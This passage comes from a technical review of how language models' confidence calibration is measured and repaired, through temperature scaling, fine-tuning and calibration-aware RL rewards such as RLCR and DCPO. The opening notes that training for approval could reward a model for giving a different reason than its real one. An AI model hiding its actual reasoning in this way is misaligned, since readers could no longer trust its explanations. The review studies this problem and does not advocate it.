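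The unconvincing explanations probably have the same cause as the fine-tuned Llama's repetitive reasoning. Both kinds of training graded only the answer, so nothing kept the explanations useful. Rewarding convincing explanations would fix that problem but could make wrong answers more persuasive.

Researchers disagree about how often being convincing conflicts with being faithful. Ley and colleagues suspect that RLHF makes larger models less faithful by rewarding text that seems coherent to people. Siegel and colleagues expect little conflict on commonsense questions, because an accurate model's real reasons are likely to seem plausible to people. They see more danger where people would object to the real reason, such as a bias against a group of job applicants, because training for approval then rewards the model for giving a different reason.

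More faithful explanations might help readers in such cases, but the researchers who tried to train models to give them haven't tested this. Cheah and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the explanations, and Doi and colleagues left for future work the question of whether theirs help people predict what a model will do. A useful experiment would show readers the same right and wrong answers with explanations from before and after such training, and measure whether readers became better at telling which answers to accept.

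## How calibration can be repaired, and at what cost

A developer can lower a model's calibration error without changing any of its answers. If the model is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 0.9, the developer can report 0.7 for those questions instead. A more useful model therefore doesn't have to be worse calibrated. But finding the correction requires questions with known answers, and the correction may not work for other kinds of questions. It also can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the model gave them all 0.9.

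### Adjusting confidence after training

Temperature scaling makes this kind of correction with a single number. The developer collects questions with known answers, records the probabilities the model gives to the answer options, and finds the temperature $T$ with the lowest log loss. On new questions, each probability $p_j$ then becomes

$$\hat{p}_j = \frac{p_j^{1/T}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. With a temperature of 2, these become 0.65, 0.17, 0.12 and 0.07. The first option is still the model's answer, but the model's confidence in it has fallen by 25 percentage points.

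In scaling-binning, the developer first fits a function that converts the model's probabilities to better ones, again by minimising log loss. The developer then sorts the converted values into bins, usually ten, with equal numbers of answers in each, and replaces each value with its bin's average. If the function turns 0.99, 0.97 and 0.92 into 0.84, 0.80 and 0.73, and those three answers share a bin, all three get a confidence of 0.79. With only ten possible values, the developer can easily check each one against accuracy. Binning loses some discrimination because answers in the same bin become ties.

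Zhang and colleagues tried both methods on four text classification tasks with the base model Llama 2 7B. The table shows the results when they fitted a separate correction for each number of examples in the prompt, from zero to eight. Each ECE value is an average over those prompts, calculated from the study's figures.

| Task | No correction | Temperature scaling | Scaling-binning |
|---|---|---|---|
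| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 0.099 | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| Topic of news stories (AGNews) | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.009 |
| Whether a text supports a statement (RTE) | 0.122 | 0.120 | 0.095 |
| Whether a text supports a statement (CB) | 0.209 | 0.196 | 0.098 |

Temperature scaling barely helped, while scaling-binning removed about 90% of the error on the first two tasks. (The paper prints an average of 0.139 for temperature scaling on SST-2, but the individual figures average 0.082.) The claim that scaling-binning brought expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1 is true only of the averages. ECE stayed above 0.1 at four of the six example counts on CB and at two on RTE.

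Some of the remaining error on CB may be noise. The reported accuracies, such as 0.339 and 0.482, match 19 and 27 correct answers out of 56, so CB probably has only 56 test questions. With so few questions spread over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model could have a sizeable ECE.

It's not obvious why scaling-binning did so much better. Replacing values with their bin's average leaves the overall average confidence unchanged, so binning can't correct general overconfidence. The fitted function must have done that, perhaps because it was more flexible than a single temperature. The comparison doesn't test the two steps separately. It also doesn't include AUROC, so it is unclear how much binning reduced discrimination.

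A correction fitted to one kind of prompt doesn't always suit another. When Zhang and colleagues fitted the scaling-binning function to prompts without examples and used it for all prompts, average ECE on SST-2 was 0.052 instead of 0.010. A temperature fitted the same way made calibration worse on AGNews, raising average ECE from 0.091 to 0.108. Temperature scaling worked best when they fitted a new temperature to each prompt, which is a lot of work for a user who changes prompts often.

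These tests used a base model that answered directly, so they don't show how well either method corrects miscalibration caused by fine-tuning or chain of thought. Temperature scaling has worked better on tuned models. For example, a temperature of 2.5 fixed most of the miscalibration in Anthropic's RLHF model.

If the base model is available, a developer could calibrate the tuned model without known answers by choosing the temperature that brings its confidence into line with the base model's, which is often well calibrated. The developer should use only questions on which the two models choose the same answer. Suppose the base model is right 60% of the time and the tuned model 70%. Matching their confidence on all questions would lower the tuned model's confidence to about 60%, 10 points too low. On questions where they agree, both are right equally often, so the base model's confidence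 is a suitable target. But the models probably agree more on easy questions, so the resulting temperature may be too low for the rest.

Other repairs measure confidence differently and leave the probabilities unchanged. Showing the model its own answer as user text requires one more query. Agreement confidence, which is often the better calibrated measure after a chain of thought, requires perhaps ten.

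### Fine-tuning on questions with known answers

In 2025, Xiao and colleagues tried to restore calibration by training preference-tuned models further. They trained on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and two other sets, and tested the models on 2,000 more. Their first method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains the model only to predict the letter of the right answer. Their second, regularised CFT (RCFT), also trains it to predict the text of the question and penalises gaps between confidence and accuracy.

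| Model | As released: accuracy, ECE | After CFT: accuracy, ECE | After RCFT: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tülu | 62.3%, 0.195 | 64.1%, 0.024 | 83.4%, 0.090 |
| Vicuna-7B | 43.4%, 0.142 | 44.8%, 0.038 | 60.2%, 0.047 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 62.1%, 0.156 | 66.1%, 0.054 | 85.1%, 0.099 |
| Mistral-7B with DPO | 63.3%, 0.201 | 65.1%, 0.065 | 83.0%, 0.098 |

CFT reduced ECE by 10 to 17 points while accuracy rose by no more than four, so most of the improvement came from better confidence estimates. Despite its name, CFT contains no calibration term, because Xiao and colleagues found that adding one made little difference. It is therefore ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the right answers, and its results fit the earlier evidence that next-token training produces good calibration on questions like those in the training data.

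CFT's advantage over temperature scaling is less clear. CFT had the lower ECE for every model when the researchers looked only at the chosen answer, but temperature scaling did better for every model when they counted the probabilities of all four options. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that wasn't in the training data, CFT was much better calibrated for Olmo and Mistral, but temperature scaling was better for Vicuna and about equal for Llama. ARC-Challenge is a mild test of transfer, since it also consists of multiple-choice exam questions.

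CFT did little harm to the models' general usefulness. GPT-4 preferred responses from after CFT to those from before it between 46% and 62% of the time, depending on the model.

RCFT's large gains in accuracy call for some caution. It would be surprising if a model learned enough from 3,000 questions to raise its score by about 20 points, and on ARC-Challenge the RCFT models were no more accurate overall than the CFT ones. Overlap between the training and test questions is one possible explanation for the gains.

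### Whether a model can be too accurate to calibrate

Xiao and colleagues explain RCFT's higher ECE using a theoretical critical threshold, the highest accuracy a model can have with an ECE of zero. A model below the threshold, in the "calibratable regime", can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, but perfect calibration is impossible for a model above it, in the "non-calibratable regime". They believe that preference-tuned models are usually below the threshold and that RCFT pushed theirs above it.

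The impossibility follows from the definition. If a model above the threshold had an ECE of zero, it would be the most accurate perfectly calibrated model, and the threshold would be higher. So the definition doesn't show that any real model is above the threshold.

The RCFT models may still be calibratable. The Llama model answered 83.4% of the test questions correctly, so reporting a confidence of 0.834 for every answer would bring its ECE on those questions to zero without changing its accuracy. That constant confidence would not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, but the theory requires only a low ECE. The same method works at any accuracy, so the non-calibratable regime contains no models unless something prevents the network from producing the adjusted probabilities. Two of the theorems behind the theory rule out such a limit by assuming that a model can represent any probability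 distribution.

The higher ECE after RCFT is therefore better explained by how the researchers trained the models. Training on the question text without the calibration penalty gave 90% accuracy and poor calibration. Training on the penalty alone drove the model towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and 25% accuracy. So a developer who uses ECE as a training target has to balance it against accuracy.

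### Changing what RLHF rewards

Reward models' preference for high confidence can leave a model's stated confidence badly calibrated. Leng and colleagues tried two ways of preventing this during PPO training, both without using an answer key.

The first method, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. The researchers took pairs of better and worse responses and added a random high or low confidence score to each. The reward model learned to prefer the high score on the better response and the low score on the worse one. The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. It removes the stated confidence from the response, gets a reward $\hat{r}$ for what remains, and compares this with a running average $\bar{r}$ of recent rewards. The final reward is

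$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5),$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If a response scores one point above the average, stating complete confidence adds a point and stating zero confidence takes one away. If it scores one point below, the signs are reversed.

With PPO-M, Llama 3 8B's ECE on school maths problems was 6.4 points lower than with standard PPO, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. If the model was overconfident throughout, the accuracy gain accounts for 2.7 points of the fall in ECE, and lower stated confidence accounts for only the remaining 3.7 or so. The researchers report that both methods generally improved AUROC, which is better evidence than the fall in ECE that the confidence became more informative.

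Neither method teaches the model to state the right confidence level, though. The PPO-C reward is linear in $s$, so the best choice is always 0 or 1. A model that expects its response to be slightly better than average gets the highest reward by stating complete certainty. PPO-M only compares high scores with low ones, so it doesn't directly train the model to prefer 60% to 90%. Both methods also depend on a reward model's ranking of responses by quality, which isn't the same as correctness.

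### Why honest confidence can earn the most reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a reward that favours the honest number. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), asks the model to reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and then state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the usual RLVR reward, and the second is the Brier score for that answer.

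If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the reward for a given answer is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. The reward is then $p^2$, which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. A model that maximises this reward therefore gives the answer most likely to be right and states an accurate confidence in it.

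Suppose a model can choose between answer A, which has a 60% chance of being right, and answer B, which has a 40% chance.

| Answer and stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| A, 60% | 0.36 |
| A, 90% | 0.27 |
| A, 100% | 0.20 |
| B, 40% | 0.16 |
| A deliberately wrong answer, 0% | 0 |

The last row shows why the reward needs both terms. With the Brier term alone, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, the highest possible reward, while an honest 60% would earn −0.24. If log loss replaced the Brier term in the full reward, A with an honest 60% would earn $0.6 - 0.673 = -0.073$, and a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would again earn more. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with any proper scoring rule whose penalties are bounded, which rules out log loss.

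The table compares Qwen2.5-7B trained with RLVR and with RLCR, once on maths and once on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. It lists accuracy, then AUROC and ECE for stated confidence.

| Trained on, tested on | Base model | RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, HotpotQA | 39.7%, 0.54, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.50, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.69, 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, six other sets | 53.3%, 0.54, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.50, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.68, 0.21 |
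| Maths, maths | 56.1%, 0.56, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.47, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.67, 0.10 |
| Maths, five other sets | 47.8%, 0.53, 0.45 | 52.5%, 0.52, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.60, 0.25 |

RLVR lowered ECE on the kinds of question used in training, but only because accuracy rose. For the HotpotQA model, accuracy plus ECE is 1.00 on both HotpotQA and the other datasets, so its stated confidence was probably 100% on almost every question. That confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance at distinguishing correct answers from errors.

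RLCR was nearly as accurate as RLVR within the training domain and far better calibrated. It also improved discrimination, so the improvement didn't come only from lower stated confidence. The ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA may be unusually low because the researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the prompt often made it clear that information was missing. Outside the training domain, ECE was still between 0.21 and 0.25, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

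Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the written analysis of uncertainty. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the RLVR model to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Averaging the confidence from several analyses of the same answer helped RLCR a little more, but required generating each analysis.

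A simpler repair might have done almost as well within the training domain. On HotpotQA, the RLVR model's answer-token probabilities had an ECE of 0.36, but their AUROC was 0.72, slightly better than that of RLCR's stated confidence. The probabilities already helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so a correction fitted to some labelled questions could have removed most of the calibration error. But this wouldn't have worked for the maths model, whose token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.52 on maths problems.

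### Whether training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that improving accuracy and improving calibration conflict during training. They prove that, for an overconfident model, the change that most improves accuracy and the change that most improves calibration push the model in opposing directions.

The proof treats confidence as an average of fixed scores, one for each response the model might write. It assumes that right responses tend to score higher than wrong ones. To lower its average confidence, the model has to write fewer high-scoring responses, which reduces accuracy because those responses are more often right.

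This doesn't describe stated confidence very well. A model can write the same solution and answer but end with "60%" instead of "90%", which lowers its confidence without making it less accurate. Temperature scaling does something similar for token probabilities.

The proof also treats accuracy as fixed when calculating the best change for calibration, although raising accuracy can itself reduce overconfidence. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and its scores average 0.95 for right responses and 0.825 for wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.90, which is 30 points too high. If training raises accuracy to 70% by making right responses more common, average confidence rises to 0.91, but the gap shrinks to 21 points. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, raising accuracy in this way cannot widen the gap.

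RLCR's proof and this one are therefore compatible. The first shows that a single reward can be maximised by giving the best answer with calibrated confidence, while the second concerns individual training steps under restrictive assumptions. Training could still lose accuracy on the way to that optimum, and Ma and colleagues have some evidence that it does. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems and averaged the results over five sets of test problems. Their own method is decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO).

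| Training | Confidence measure | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, rewarding only right answers | Token probability | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO, rewarding only right answers | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8% | 0.128 |

RLCR is nearly four points less accurate than GRPO in the first row but less than one point behind in the second, because asking the GRPO model to state its confidence lowered its accuracy by three points. RLCR was more accurate than GRPO on three of the five sets. Its largest loss was on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, where it scored 32.8% to GRPO's 40.0%. That test has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems. RLCR was also less accurate on all three programming sets, by one to five points.

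One possible reason for losses on hard problems is that RLCR gives the model less incentive to solve them. With a stated confidence of $q$, the reward is $1 - (1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, a difference of $2q$. If the model honestly states 10% confidence on a hard problem, the difference is only 0.2, compared with 1 under RLVR. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of attempts at a problem, which would cancel this effect if every attempt stated the same confidence. When stated confidence varies between attempts, some of the variation in reward comes from the confidence rather than the solution.

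DCPO avoids this by rewarding different parts of the response separately. The reward for correctness affects only the reasoning and answer tokens, and the reward for calibration affects only the stated confidence tokens. When the researchers removed this separation, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258. This is good evidence that separating the rewards helps, and it shows that the conflict is avoidable.

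But DCPO gives up RLCR's guarantee that a model earns the most reward by stating its actual chance of being right. DCPO penalises the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence and a target, which combines the correctness of the answer with the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose that share is 60%, the two are weighted equally, and the model can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones. The target is then 0.8 for right attempts and 0.3 for wrong ones, so the model minimises its average error by always stating 80%, even though it is right only 60% of the time. In practice, DCPO's calibration was still slightly better than RLCR's.

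### The latest results on unfamiliar questions

RLCR's main weakness is calibration on questions unlike those used in training. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, try to improve this by asking the model for two numbers, its confidence in its reasoning and its confidence in its answer. They modify the RLCR reward by subtracting a penalty for any difference between the two numbers when the answer is right, and for confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong.

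Three models were trained on maths problems, then tested on six sets of maths problems and six sets of other questions. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, AUROC and ECE.

| Model and test questions | RLVR | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 56.9%, 0.45, 0.40 | 54.8%, 0.58, 0.22 | 56.5%, 0.60, 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other | 47.6%, 0.50, 0.50 | 46.0%, 0.54, 0.20 | 47.3%, 0.54, 0.16 |
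| Qwen3-8B, maths | 66.6%, 0.66, 0.32 | 66.0%, 0.76, 0.16 | 66.1%, 0.83, 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B, other | 47.2%, 0.55, 0.48 | 51.0%, 0.66, 0.22 | 51.6%, 0.69, 0.17 |
| Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, maths | 59.5%, 0.51, 0.35 | 52.1%, 0.80, 0.29 | 56.7%, 0.81, 0.25 |
| Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, other | 40.5%, 0.52, 0.53 | 42.1%, 0.64, 0.28 | 43.3%, 0.64, 0.19 |

On maths, both calibration methods reduced accuracy compared with RLVR. The drop ranged from less than half a point for Qwen2.5-7B with RL-ARC to more than seven points for Llama with RLCR. Llama's drop was less than half as large with RL-ARC. On other questions, both methods were more accurate than RLVR for two of the three models. These mixed results suggest that usefulness and calibration don't have to conflict.

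RL-ARC had the lowest ECE in every row, but on unfamiliar questions it improved discrimination over RLCR for only one model. Its penalties may explain this, because they reward a model for stating slightly less confidence than its actual chance of being right. If both penalties have a weight of 0.5 and an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states about 54%. A general shift towards lower confidence helps a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but it doesn't identify which answers are wrong. With an AUROC of 0.54, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence on those questions was barely better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones, despite an ECE of 0.16.

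Lee and Lee also trained a separate estimator to predict whether the RLVR model's answers are right, which leaves the model and its accuracy unchanged. On maths, the estimator for Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.60 for RL-ARC. On other questions, its AUROC dropped to 0.51. Developers may therefore do better with a separate estimator if they have labelled examples of the questions users will ask, but they have more reason to train the model itself if they can't predict those questions.
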